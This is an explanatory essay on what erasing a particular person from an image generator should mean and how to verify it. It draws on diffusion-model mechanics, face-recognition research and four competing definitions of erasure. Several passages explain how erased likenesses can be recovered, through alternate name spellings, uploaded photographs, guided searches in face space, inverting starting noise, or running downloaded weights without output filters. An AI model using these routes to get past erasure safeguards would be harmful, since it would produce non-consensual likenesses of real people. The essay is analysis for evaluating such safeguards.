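# What erasing a specific person from an image generator should mean, and how to verify it

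## How an image generator comes to depict a particular person

An image generator is a program that produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Many generators can depict real people because their developers trained them on captioned photographs from the web, including plenty of actors and politicians. Researchers have responded with concept erasure, which changes a trained generator, or its inner activity while it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen subject. The subject may be an artist's style, a cartoon character, nudity or a person. A person chosen for erasure is called the target.

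An image generator can get a person's face from its training or from a photograph supplied with the request. On 7 July 2026, Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image in its Meta AI assistant, with a feature that let users type the handle of a public Instagram account and receive pictures of the account holder. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), the feature covered any adult's public account, Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness, and account holders who objected had to opt out. The talent agency CAA called for affirmative consent instead, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members to switch the setting off. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, admitting in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark".

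Veiga (2026) reported in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* that Meta had automatically made the photos on all public accounts usable as references for new images. The generator did not need any prior information about the account holder, so it could depict someone with forty followers as readily as a film star. Removing a person from the training data would presumably not have stopped the product from drawing them.

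### From noise to a picture

Diffusion models, which Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, call the dominant approach to high-quality image generation, are at bottom networks that remove noise. To train one, the developer takes an image, compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent, written $z_0$) and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

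The step number $t$ sets the proportions of image and noise in the mixture. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1, the image is nearly intact; at 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 of the image plus 0.6 of the noise; near 0, it is almost all noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the image's caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to shrink the squared difference between that estimate and the noise the developer added. After training on enough captioned photographs, the weights encode what pictures with a given caption tend to look like, including the faces in them.

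Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts from a latent of pure random noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats this on the slightly cleaner result. A few dozen rounds are enough. *Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) used 25. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Because the starting noise differs each time, one prompt yields many different pictures, so saying that a generator can depict a particular person is a statement about how often it does.

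A separate network called a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the openly available family of models that most erasure researchers work on, each vector has 768 numbers. The encoder also mixes information between tokens, so a name affects the vectors of other tokens in the prompt.

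The token vectors influence the picture through cross-attention layers, which recur throughout the denoising network. For each patch of the unfinished picture, each layer computes a query vector, and for each token, it computes a key vector and a value vector. It scores every key against the patch's query, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted mix of values to the patch. With the prompt "Brad Pitt on a beach", the name tends to get a lot of weight in patches where a face is forming. The layer computes keys and values by multiplying the token vectors by two matrices, one for keys and another for values, which is why many erasure methods edit those matrices.

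There remains guidance strength, a setting that controls how hard the prompt pulls. In each round the program estimates the noise once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

If the model's estimate for some number in the latent is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a strength $s$ of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. Higher strengths usually produce pictures that match the prompt more closely and vary less. A name that doesn't produce the person's likeness at a low strength might do so at a high one, so an erasure result is hard to interpret unless the strength is reported.

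### Putting a number on a face

Researchers have to look at the generated pictures to find out whether the target appears in them, because the generator has no file on each person that an engineer could inspect. They generate thousands of pictures, so they mostly use software to check them.

A face embedding is a list of numbers, computed by software, that comes out similar for different photographs of the same person. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used recognition network that produces embeddings of 512 numbers. During training, each person in the data has a centre, a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the network is trained to place every photograph closer to its own person's centre than to anyone else's. The training method adds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between a photograph and its own person's centre before the comparison, so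 a photograph that is only slightly closer to the right centre still counts as an error. This packs photographs of one person tightly together and opens gaps between people.

ArcFace similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such embeddings. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, the faces (3, 4) and (4, 3) would both have length 5, and their similarity would be (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The faces (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so by this measure they would have nothing in common.

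Real faces fall between these extremes. On a standard test set, Deng and colleagues found that photographs lay on average 28 degrees from their own person's centre (a cosine of about 0.88), while the nearest other person's centre was 67 degrees away (about 0.40). Two photographs of the same person will normally score lower than a photograph compared with that person's centre, and a change of pose or a gap of years lowers the score further, so there is no universal cut-off above which two faces count as the same person.

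The other common tool, a celebrity classifier, outputs a name. Erasure researchers usually use the Celebrity Detector that GIPHY (2019), a search engine for animated images, released to the public. It covers just over 2,300 famous people, chosen from the company's 50,000 most popular searches. It finds the faces in a picture, turns each one into a feature vector, and assigns it a name with a confidence score. In GIPHY's validation on almost 1,000 celebrities, 98% of the names were right when the tool named only the 75% of faces it was most confident about. To test an erasure, a researcher prompts the altered generator with the target's name many times and counts how often the classifier still returns that name.

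The classifier can identify only the 2,300 people on its list, whereas ArcFace similarity needs only a reference photograph. Neither tool directly measures whether a person would recognise the face, and their results can differ from human judgements and from each other.

### Name, photograph, further training

The most familiar way to generate a particular person's face is to type their name. This works only if the training data contained enough pictures of the person. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many are enough. Training a series of generators on increasing numbers of photographs of one person would have cost millions of dollars, so the researchers used existing versions of Stable Diffusion. They picked 400 celebrities and 400 politicians whose numbers of photographs in the training data varied widely, generated 1,000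 pictures of each person, and compared these with the training photographs using face embeddings. Similarity stays near 0 for rarely pictured people, then jumps at about 364 photographs for celebrities and 234 for politicians in versions 1.1 and 1.5, and at 527 and 369 in version 2.1. Ratings by fifteen people largely agreed with the scores.

The estimate assumes that every photograph contributes equally, which is not always true. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images but is alone in only six of them, and the generator draws her poorly. Thandiwe Newton has 172 images under that spelling, well below the threshold, yet she scores 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts score 0.01 and 0.04. The data contains another 12,177 images of her as Thandie Newton, and the text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same vector (their cosine is 0.96), so blocking a name also requires accounting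 for names with similar vectors.

On these figures, an image generator cannot depict most private individuals by name. An identity-conditioned generator can still depict them, because it takes a face embedding or a photograph in place of a name. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues made one by altering Stable Diffusion 1.5. They fixed the prompt to "photo of a person" with a placeholder before "person", and inserted the person's ArcFace embedding at the placeholder's position, padded with zeros from 512 to 768 numbers. They then continued training the text encoder and the denoising network on about 21 million face images of a million people, until the model followed the embedding and ignored the rest of the prompt.

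To test whether Arc2Face had merely memorised the million people in its training data, Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues gave it 500 faces invented by a different generator. Its outputs had an average similarity of 0.74 to the input face and 0.37 to the closest training image. So the model had learned a general ability to turn embeddings into faces, including the faces of people it has no data on. The 0.74 is slightly inflated because ArcFace supplied both the input and the score, though the researchers report similar comparisons with another recognition network. Related systems such as IP-Adapter and InstantID keep the written prompt and add the face as an extra input, so a user can describe a scene and supply the person to put in it. Erasing a name would not obviously prevent any of these systems from depicting someone. Arc2Face has no name to erase, and Cancino Estrada and colleagues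 point out that prompt-based erasure methods do not apply to it directly.

A user can also teach the generator a new face by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train the finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. DreamBooth, a method from 2022, fine-tunes the model on several photographs of one subject and links that subject to a rare word, which the user can then use like a name in any prompt. The method also trains on ordinary pictures of people so that the model doesn't turn every person into the new subject.

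DreamBooth in its original form changes the whole denoising network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a 768 by 320 weight matrix, which holds 245,760 numbers, a rank-4 correction is the product of two matrices, 768 by 4 and 4 by 320, which together hold 4,352. People can share the resulting small file and attach it to any copy of the same model. Verma and colleagues' threshold of several hundred photographs does not apply here, because they estimated it for the original training run. HyperDreamBooth, a later method that uses LoRA, needs only one photograph. After such tuning, the person's likeness is stored in the user's correction, which the original developer cannot control.

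### An old model as the test bed

Researchers still do much of their erasure testing on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. This is reasonable, since anyone can download and alter the model, and a shared test bed makes methods comparable. But results on it do not transfer reliably, even within the same family. In *AEGIS* (2026), a method designed to resist attacks erased less effectively on version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and different training data, than on 1.4. The targets were nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches, not people. The method in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reached an average erasure rate of 96.8% over six concepts on version 1.4 but only 74.6% on SDXL, a larger successor. It reached 96.8% again on Stable Diffusion 3, which is newer than SDXL, so a model's age alone does not explain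 the drop.

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers and use an additional text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) states that most existing erasure methods therefore cannot run on them without adaptation. Researchers have begun to adapt these methods. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) shows examples from a version of FLUX that no longer draws Barack Obama but still draws Will Smith.

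Current commercial systems differ even more from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Meta says Muse Image plans a layout, searches the web and blends several reference pictures before the user gets an image. An experiment that removes a name from Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore good evidence about names in that network, but weak evidence about whether the same person would reappear in a product that accepts photographs.

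Suppose a developer promises to erase someone from an image generator. The altered generator then draws a stranger when a user types the person's name, but draws the right person when a user uploads a snapshot of them. Whether the developer has kept the promise depends on what counts as success, which the word "erasure" doesn't specify. Even with an agreed definition, it would be hard to verify that the developer had met it, because the usual evidence is a similarity score or a classifier's list of celebrities, and the people most likely to recognise the target are those who already know the face.

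## What makes a face recognisable as one person

A generator still produces someone's likeness if viewers recognise that person in its pictures, so a definition of erasure has to fit the way people recognise faces. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly by altering photographs and recording when people stop seeing the same person. Recognition depends a lot on whether the viewer already knows the face.

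### Knowing a face

In 2011 the psychologists Rob Jenkins and Mike Burton, with two colleagues, gave British volunteers 40 photographs, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities, and asked them to make one pile for each person. The volunteers, who knew neither celebrity, typically made seven or eight piles, and one made 16. Dutch volunteers, who knew both, typically made two. The British volunteers rarely put the two celebrities in the same pile, but they mistook different photographs of the same celebrity for different people.

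The photographs in that experiment varied a lot, but strangers' faces are hard to match even in good, similar photographs. Megreya and Bindemann (2018), in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, showed 60 students in Qatar pairs of front-facing greyscale images with neutral expressions. In the matching pairs, both images came from the same session, moments apart and in the same light. With unlimited time to decide whether each pair showed one person or two, the students were right about 84% of the time for Arab faces and 75% for Caucasian faces, where guessing would give 50%. Professionals don't reliably do better. Megreya and Bindemann cite earlier research in which passport officers' accuracy ranged from near chance to near perfect, apparently regardless of experience.

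People can recognise a face they know from much worse pictures than a face they don't. In 1999 Burton and colleagues showed security-camera footage of university lecturers to students who knew them, students who didn't, and police officers. The students who knew the lecturers identified them very accurately. The others did poorly, including the police officers, despite their professional experience. Hiding the lecturers' faces reduced recognition far more than hiding their bodies or their walk. Karen Lander and colleagues found in 2001 that pixelating or blurring a famous face, as broadcasters do to protect someone's identity, doesn't reliably prevent recognition, particularly in a moving clip.

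Familiarity also helps people recognise a face that is blended with others. The Max Planck Society's *How little information our brain needs to recognize a face* (2025) describes an experiment with images that blended several people's faces. On average, participants recognised half of the faces in a blend. With ten faces in the blend they did no better than chance, but they recognised friends and relatives more reliably. So if a generator blends the target's face with a few others, strangers might not recognise the target while friends and relatives still do.

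Young and Burton (2018), in *Are we face experts*, conclude that people are experts at recognising familiar faces, but are experts with unfamiliar ones only in the limited sense that experience affects their performance. One explanation, from *Identity in the spotlight*, an article on matching faces from parts that don't overlap, is that meeting someone many times in different conditions teaches a viewer what stays constant in that person's appearance. Someone who has seen only one photograph can't tell which details belong to the person and which come from the lighting, the lens or how the person looked that day. Memory experiments fit this account. People remember a stranger's face well when tested with the photograph they studied and much less well with a different one, but changing the photograph hardly affects their memory for familiar faces.

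Online workers who check an erasure by comparing generated faces with a reference photograph are matching unfamiliar faces, so they will sometimes say "different person" about a picture that the target's friends would recognise at once.

### Faces as points

Psychologists often describe the differences between faces with a model called face space, which Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. Each image of a face is a point, each dimension is a feature that varies between faces, and the average face is at the centre. The further apart two points are, the more different the faces look. Images of one person occupy a small region, because pose, light, age and expression all change how the face looks a little. Recognising someone means judging that a new image falls inside that person's region.

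Valentine didn't specify what the dimensions are. In 2004 Michael Lewis calculated that 15 to 22 dimensions would be enough to tell apart the thousands of faces a person can remember.

Small changes to a face along several dimensions add up. In *A novel, rapid, quantitative method for face discrimination*, Walter and Bex (2024) used a computer model built from 200 real faces, with 199 adjustable components for face shape. They measured how far one component had to move before volunteers said that two faces belonged to different people. The average was 3.76 standard deviations for the first ten components and 14.67 for the last 49, because the early components account for most of the variation among real faces and a step along them changes the face more. When Walter and Bex moved two components together, each had to move only about 1/1.40 as far. This is almost exactly what straight-line distance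 predicts, since two equal steps at right angles take you √2, or 1.41, times as far as one. Only eight people took part in each experiment, but it is plausible that a generated face can stop being recognisable as the target through several changes that a viewer would overlook one at a time.

Every face in this space also has an anti-face, which is the same distance from the average in the opposite direction. For example, if the only two dimensions were lip thickness and eyebrow thickness, both measured from the average, a face at (2, −1) would have thick lips and thin eyebrows. Its anti-face, at (−2, 1), would have thin lips and thick eyebrows and look like a different person.

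In 2001 David Leopold and colleagues found that the two faces are nonetheless linked in perception. Looking at one face for a while changes how the next one appears, much as a stationary scene seems to drift after you have watched a waterfall. Leopold's team had viewers look at an anti-face and then at faces on the line between the average and the original. *Face Adaptation Effects*, a review of such experiments, reports that this made the original person easier to recognise. The benefit was specific to test faces on the same line as the anti-face.

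An anti-face therefore carries information about the original, even though no viewer would recognise the original in it. Anyone who knows the average face can reverse the signs of (−2, 1) to recover (2, −1). If an erasure method always replaced the target with the target's anti-face, viewers would see a stranger, but anyone who knew the average face could work out the target's face from the stranger's.

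An image generator can contain something like a face space too, and people can search it. Suchow, Peterson and Griffiths (2018), in *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity*, trained a network on 3,353 portraits so that each point in its internal space corresponded to a face. They gave participants a verbal target, such as "Barack Obama", and a set of portraits with small random variations. In each round, ten people ranked the portraits by resemblance to the target, and the program moved towards the features of the higher-ranked ones. They report that the search efficiently found regions matching the targets, but they didn't ask new viewers to name the resulting faces, so it isn't clear how good the likenesses were. They also leave open whether such a space contains every person's face.

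### Critical features

Neither Valentine's model nor the computer version specifies which visible features matter most. Abudarham and Yovel (2016), in *Reverse engineering the face space*, investigated this using photographs of 100 men, all white and without glasses or facial hair. Volunteers rated the faces on 20 features, such as lip thickness and the distance between the eyes. They agreed closely on some features and poorly on others, with a median correlation between raters of 0.80 for lip thickness but 0.34 for mouth size. Abudarham and Yovel reasoned that people rely most on features whose differences they can reliably see.

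To test this, they edited 15 of the faces in Photoshop, replacing features with ones from other men. In one version they replaced five features with high agreement: lip thickness, hair colour, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness. In another they replaced five with low agreement: mouth size, eye distance, face proportion, skin colour and nose size. Online participants compared each edited face with a different, unedited photograph of the same man and answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the same person) to 6 (definitely different people). Because even two real photographs of one man don't always get a 1, Abudarham and Yovel converted the ratings to a score:

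$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{edited pair} - \text{same-person pair}}{\text{different-people pairs} - \text{same-person pair}}$$

If viewers give a 3.5 to the edited pair, a 2 to two real photographs of the man, and a 5 to photographs of different men, the score is (3.5 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the editing made no difference, and 1 means the edited face looked like another man.

Replacing the five high-agreement features with ones as different as possible gave a score of 1.03, so viewers saw a stranger. Replacing the five low-agreement features gave 0.47. The choice of features mattered more than the size of the edits. When the high-agreement features were taken from randomly chosen men, the faces moved a shorter distance in the 20-feature space than they did with the low-agreement edits (16.3 against 20.8), but the score was still 0.92.

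Abudarham and Yovel call the high-agreement features critical and say that changing the others does not change a face's identity. That second claim is too strong for a score of 0.47, which is nearly halfway to a stranger's score. The label "five features" is also slightly inaccurate, because pasting in another man's hair sometimes changed the hair length and forehead height too.

The researchers also suggest that some features matter more for identifying a person because they change less when the head turns. When they asked people to compare a face seen from the front with one turned to the side, agreement fell most for jaw width, chin shape, face proportion, and the shape and size of the nose. It fell less for eyebrow thickness, eye colour and eye shape.

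The result extends from strangers' faces to famous ones. Abudarham, Bate and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental prosopagnosics and super recognizers rely on the same facial features*, edited photographs of ten American celebrities, including George Clooney, and asked people to identify them. Participants saw the versions with five changes first, then those with four, and so on down to the original, so that seeing an easier version could not help them identify a harder one. The researchers counted only celebrities whom the participant recognised in the unedited photograph. With four or five critical features changed, almost nobody recognised the faces. Changing non-critical features reduced recognition much more gradually.

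The edits always came in the same order, starting with lip thickness and hair, which may have affected the results. Abudarham and colleagues had reversed the order in an earlier experiment and found a similar overall pattern, but hair had the largest effect of any single feature. *Critical features for face recognition* (2019), which reported that experiment, also found that a face-recognition network relied on the same critical features as people did.

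### Super-recognisers

Super-recognisers are people who recognise faces far better than most. Psychologists usually select them by scores about two standard deviations above average on more than one test, which fewer than 2.5% of people reach. Abudarham and colleagues gave the celebrity task to 33 of them. With two or three critical features changed, they recognised more celebrities than ordinary participants did, but with four or five changed they failed, as ordinary participants did. Changing five non-critical features barely affected them.

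Davies-Thompson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Feature Change Detection Ability in Developmental Prosopagnosia and Super-Recognisers*, showed people two faces in quick succession and asked whether they were the same. The super-recognisers' clearest advantage was in correctly answering "same". They were, if anything, slightly worse than ordinary participants at noticing that the eyes had changed. After erasure, a few people may therefore still easily recognise a half-altered face that most people no longer recognise.

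### Why the rankings differ

In other experiments, different features mattered most. In *Facial feature representations in visual working memory*, Kuuramo and Kurki (2025) divided the face into seven regions and blended each region separately between two people, by random amounts. Twenty volunteers saw a face for a quarter of a second and another a few seconds later, and judged whether they were the same person. Each volunteer did 2,880 trials. Kuuramo and Kurki then used reverse correlation to calculate each region's weight, meaning how strongly a change in that region affected the answers. The eyes accounted for about 28% of the total weight, followed by the mouth and then the eyebrows. The forehead, nose, jaw and cheeks counted for less.

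Megreya and Bindemann measured how well students matched faces, then told each student to concentrate on the eyebrows, the eyes or the ears. For Arab faces, the eyebrow group improved from 82.3% to 89.9%, the eye group showed no reliable change, and the ear group fell from 82.8% to 74.8%. None of the instructions helped with Caucasian faces. Students who concentrated on the eyes became much worse at noticing that two Caucasian faces belonged to different people, dropping from 85.0% to 65.7%.

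Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, showed 27 forensic specialists two complete faces and a third that was fully covered. The specialists uncovered the third face one part at a time and decided which of the two people it showed. Those who could choose the parts mostly chose the ears, and made 76% of their decisions after uncovering a single part. The scoring encouraged them to stop there, because each further part lost them points. When only the ears were visible, 93% of decisions were correct. When only the forehead was visible, 94% were correct, but there were so few of these trials that the true figure could be much lower.

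These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies tested different features. Kuuramo and Kurki covered the hair and neck and didn't analyse the ears, so neither hair nor ears could rank as the most important feature. Abudarham and Yovel replaced hair but not ears, although their raters agreed about how far ears stick out as well as they agreed about eyebrow thickness (0.71 for both). Ears might have counted as critical if the researchers had replaced them too.

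The word "feature" also means different things in different studies. Kuuramo and Kurki measured the importance of regions, such as the mouth, while Abudarham and Yovel measured the importance of properties, and found that lip thickness mattered a great deal but mouth size did not. An engineer who knows only that the mouth matters therefore doesn't know which aspect of it to change.

Ears helped the specialists but hurt the students' performance. Many specialists learn on the job to compare ears. They could also see both candidates in full before deciding what to uncover, and they tended to choose parts where the two differed. The students had to use ears on every pair, even when two people had similar ears. They also had to decide whether two faces matched at all, whereas the specialists only had to pick the better of two candidates. An ear can therefore be enough to choose between two people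 without being enough to identify someone.

The ranking of features was not fixed even within one experiment. Hahn and colleagues found that the size of the difference in a given feature varied widely between pairs of faces, and that the specialists adapted to this. Eyebrows have the strongest evidence of general importance because they did well with three different methods, but two of those experiments used only white faces and the third found the benefit only for Arab faces. Abudarham and Yovel themselves expect hair colour to matter less in populations where it varies little.

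### How the parts combine

Recognising a face depends on how its parts combine as well as on the individual features, as the composite face effect shows. Young, Hellawell and Hay (1987), in *Configurational Information in Face Perception*, joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another. The halves seemed to fuse into a new, unfamiliar person, and viewers had difficulty identifying either half, although neither had changed. The interference disappeared when the pictures were turned upside down.

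Sliding the halves out of line has much the same effect as turning the picture upside down. According to the review *The Composite Face Illusion* (Murphy, Gray and Cook, 2017), this helps rule out the simple explanation that any nearby face part is distracting. As well as affecting identity, the bottom half can make the top half look older or younger, more attractive or more trustworthy.

The illusion is easy to demonstrate, and researchers agree that it exists, but they disagree on how to measure how strongly a given person experiences it. In a common version of the experiment, people decide whether the top halves of two faces are the same while the bottom halves always differ. Critics object that someone who tends to answer "different" will get a misleading score, and they add trials in which the bottom halves match. Murphy and colleagues report that people's scores on the two versions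 don't correlate.

The composite face effect occurs with left and right halves of faces as well as top and bottom ones. In *A composite face effect for vertically divided faces*, Quinn, Burton and Andrews (2025) joined half of a famous face, such as Boris Johnson's, to half of a stranger's and asked whether a given half was familiar. Participants were slower and less accurate when the halves lined up, and the effect was about as strong as with top and bottom halves.

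Eyewitnesses who help police make a picture of a suspect usually get some parts of the face right and others wrong. *Holistic face processing can inhibit recognition of forensic facial composites* reports that people who know the suspect can find such a picture hard to identify, and that this can be partly because they see the face as a whole, so the wrong parts change how the right ones look.

An altered generator could produce the same kind of picture, with the target's exact eyes and forehead above somebody else's mouth and jaw, and viewers might see a stranger. The erasure would have worked, judged by what viewers see, even though the generator could still draw half of the target's face. Someone who covered the lower half of the picture might recognise the target.

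A facial feature that survives erasure isn't necessarily enough to identify the target. According to *The role of the eye region for familiar face recognition*, it is well established that people don't effectively recognise isolated features, such as the eyes or the mouth, even though they are highly accurate at recognising people they know.

### Hair and setting

Viewers also use information from outside the face. In 1996 Pawan Sinha and Tomaso Poggio published a photograph that appeared to show Bill Clinton, then the US president, with his vice-president, Al Gore, standing behind him. They had replaced Gore's eyes, nose and mouth with Clinton's, but people still saw Gore because his hair and head shape were unchanged and he was standing where they expected a vice-president to stand.

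This was a single image, not a controlled experiment, so it can't separate the effect of the hair from that of the setting. It does fit Abudarham and colleagues' finding that changing the hair had the largest effect on whether people recognised celebrities whose faces they already knew. That is a little surprising, because earlier research suggested that hair and face shape matter mainly for strangers, and that people rely more on the eyes, nose and mouth for faces they know.

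Someone could ask an altered generator for a politician's haircut, suit and podium, and get a stranger's face that viewers take for the politician. A face-recognition network would probably miss the likeness, because such networks usually work from a close crop of the face. If the generator instead kept the politician's face and changed only the hair, people could find the politician harder to recognise while the network's similarity score stayed high.

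### What an identity-bearing feature can be

Many erasure methods find the parts of a model that represent a person and change them, which suggests looking for the features that carry the person's identity. These experiments support a limited version of that idea. A feature carries identity for particular viewers, faces and tasks if changing it makes viewers see a different person more often than an equally large change to another feature does. Lip thickness meets this standard for white men whom the viewer doesn't know, but mouth size does not.

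It doesn't follow that the feature alone identifies a person, since millions of people have thick lips. Abudarham and Yovel showed that replacing five features together can stop viewers from seeing the same man, but they didn't test whether viewers would recognise him if a stranger were given his five features. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what it takes to create a likeness.

A list of critical features for faces in general cannot replace knowledge of the target. The features that distinguish a person depend on who else they might be confused with, and people who know the target can use whatever the picture still shows. If a developer removes the top five features on such a list, the target's family may still recognise the person by another feature.

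A generator also needs thick lips, straight eyebrows and brown eyes to draw everyone else who has them. Deleting any of these features would damage pictures of those people too, but a model that keeps them all could still combine them into the target's face.

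## Four things that erasing a person could mean

A developer who says that a generator has forgotten someone might mean that typing the person's name no longer produces their face, that no method can produce it, or that the person's photographs no longer affect the generator. One of these claims can be true while the others are false.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the confusion to the phrase "machine unlearning". Researchers first used it for removal, which means undoing the effect of particular training data on a model. With generative models, they also began using it for suppression, which means making unwanted outputs less likely. Neither guarantees the other, because a model may still draw a good likeness of a person after a developer removes every photograph of them, and the photographs' effects can stay in the weights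 after the developer suppresses the likeness.

Exact definitions need a measure of whether the target appears. Suppose a model $M$ generates many pictures from an input $x$, which may be a prompt, a photograph or both. Let $p_M(x)$ be the share of those pictures that a chosen group of viewers take to be the target. The choice of group matters, because friends recognise the target in pictures that strangers would not. Let $\delta$ be the largest share that the developer is willing to accept. It has to be above zero, since viewers sometimes mistake a stranger for someone they know. Erasure could then mean any of the following:

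1. The name standard: $p_M(x) \le \delta$ for every prompt that asks for the target by name.
2. The any-input standard: $p_M(x) \le \delta$ for every input of any kind.
3. The retraining standard: the model behaves as if its developer had never trained it on the target.
4. The reference standard: the model makes the target no easier to depict than a reference model does, meaning a comparable generator that never saw the target.

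### The name standard

Typing a name is the easiest way to request a picture of someone, since it takes no skill and no photograph. Blocking the name therefore stops most casual misuse. It also lets the developer leave the rest of the model largely unchanged, because the model can still use the person's individual features to draw other people. The block is easy to check by generating pictures from prompts that contain the name and counting the likenesses.

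Even a tolerance that looks negligible in a table of results may not deter someone willing to wait a few minutes, though. If one picture in a hundred shows the target, someone who generates a hundred pictures has a 63% chance of getting at least one likeness (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The list of names should also include alternative spellings, since Verma and colleagues' example of Thandie and Thandiwe Newton shows that one spelling can substitute for another. Nicknames and translations raise the same problem. It is less clear whether "the 44th president of the United States" counts as a name, but it probably should, because the phrase doesn't describe Barack Obama's appearance, so any likeness must come from what the model learned in training. A sensible rule is that the standard covers any wording that identifies the target without describing their appearance.

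A model can meet the name standard and still have plenty of residual knowledge, meaning information about the target that remains after ordinary requests stop working. Someone who finds another way to reach that information can generate the person's face again.

### The any-input standard

People who object to a convincing fake picture of themselves, say at a party they never attended, usually care little whether the person who made it typed their name, described their face or uploaded a snapshot. Of the four standards, only this one matches what most people would understand by "it can't draw me any more".

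The trouble is that a generator that can draw any face can presumably draw the target's. The argument has three premises:

1. Viewers recognise the target in any picture whose features fall within a certain region of face space, however the picture came about.
2. The generator can draw faces in that region.
3. A user can find an input that leads the generator there.

If all three hold, some input produces a recognisable likeness, even if the generator never saw the target.

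The first premise is the safest, because viewers judge only the picture in front of them. They will recognise a face that looks like the target even if the generator built it entirely from other people's photographs.

The best support for the second premise is Arc2Face's success with invented faces, but those faces are probably fairly ordinary. The generator might do worse on heavily scarred faces or faces from populations rare in its training data. Suchow and colleagues left open whether their face space contained everyone. The premise is probably true of most people, but nobody has shown that it is true of everyone.

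The practical difficulty lies in the third premise, because a working input can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that a face has 20 independent features with four possible settings each, and that a likeness needs all 20 to be right. Someone generating faces at random would succeed about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) tries, but someone who could see whether each feature was right would need at most 80, four per feature. Real features are not this simple, but a guided search is still far easier than a random one, and a photograph makes the search unnecessary.

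Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) make a parallel argument about language models in *UnUnlearning*. They imagine a model that knows a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, but the model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing stripes as well would damage what the model knows about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning cannot stop users from reintroducing a concept this way, and that developers also need to filter requests and answers. The paper gives worked examples but no experiment, and it deliberately excludes unlearning for privacy, so it supports the argument about faces only by analogy.

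Almost no diffusion model could meet the any-input standard if it were read literally. The random noise that starts the process is also an input, and with some common ways of running the denoising steps, a user can work backwards from a photograph to a starting noise that roughly reproduces it. The model would then fail the standard for reproducing a picture of the target that the user already had, even though it contributed almost nothing.

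A developer can come close to the any-input standard only by giving something up. The generator could stop drawing realistic faces. It could avoid faces close to the target's, which would also exclude people who look similar. Or the developer could leave the model alone and add a filter that compares every generated face with the target's. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter must be able to recognise whatever it blocks, so the system keeps information about the target even if the model does not. People who download the weights can also run the model without the filter. A company can therefore approximate the standard with a general face generator only if it runs the model on its own servers.

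### The retraining standard

Some people object to the use of their photographs, whatever comes out of the generator. If a company trained on someone's holiday pictures without asking, that person has a complaint even if the generator draws them badly. Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy when the problem is missing consent. The retraining standard deals with this complaint directly, and it has the clearest definition in the literature. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $F$ the target's pictures and $U$ the unlearning method, it requires

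$$U(A(D), F) \approx A(D \setminus F)$$

The left side is the altered model, and the right side is a model that the developer trained from scratch without the target's pictures. The comparison uses distributions of models because training involves chance. Two runs on identical data end with different weights and can give different pictures for the same prompt, so no single retrained model is the correct one to compare against.

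Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks, partly because the result depends on which pictures go into $F$. $F$ could include only portraits of the target, or also family photographs, or even crowd scenes with the target in the background. Finding them all among billions of images takes software that makes mistakes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses a text encoder from a separate model, which OpenAI trained on its own captioned images. Retraining the denoising network without the target's photographs would leave whatever the encoder had learned about the name.

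The other obstacle is computation. According to *GUDA*, the direct way to test how a group of training images affects a diffusion model is to retrain the model without that group, but doing this for every group usually takes too much computation. GUDA instead approximates the result by briefly training the existing model further.

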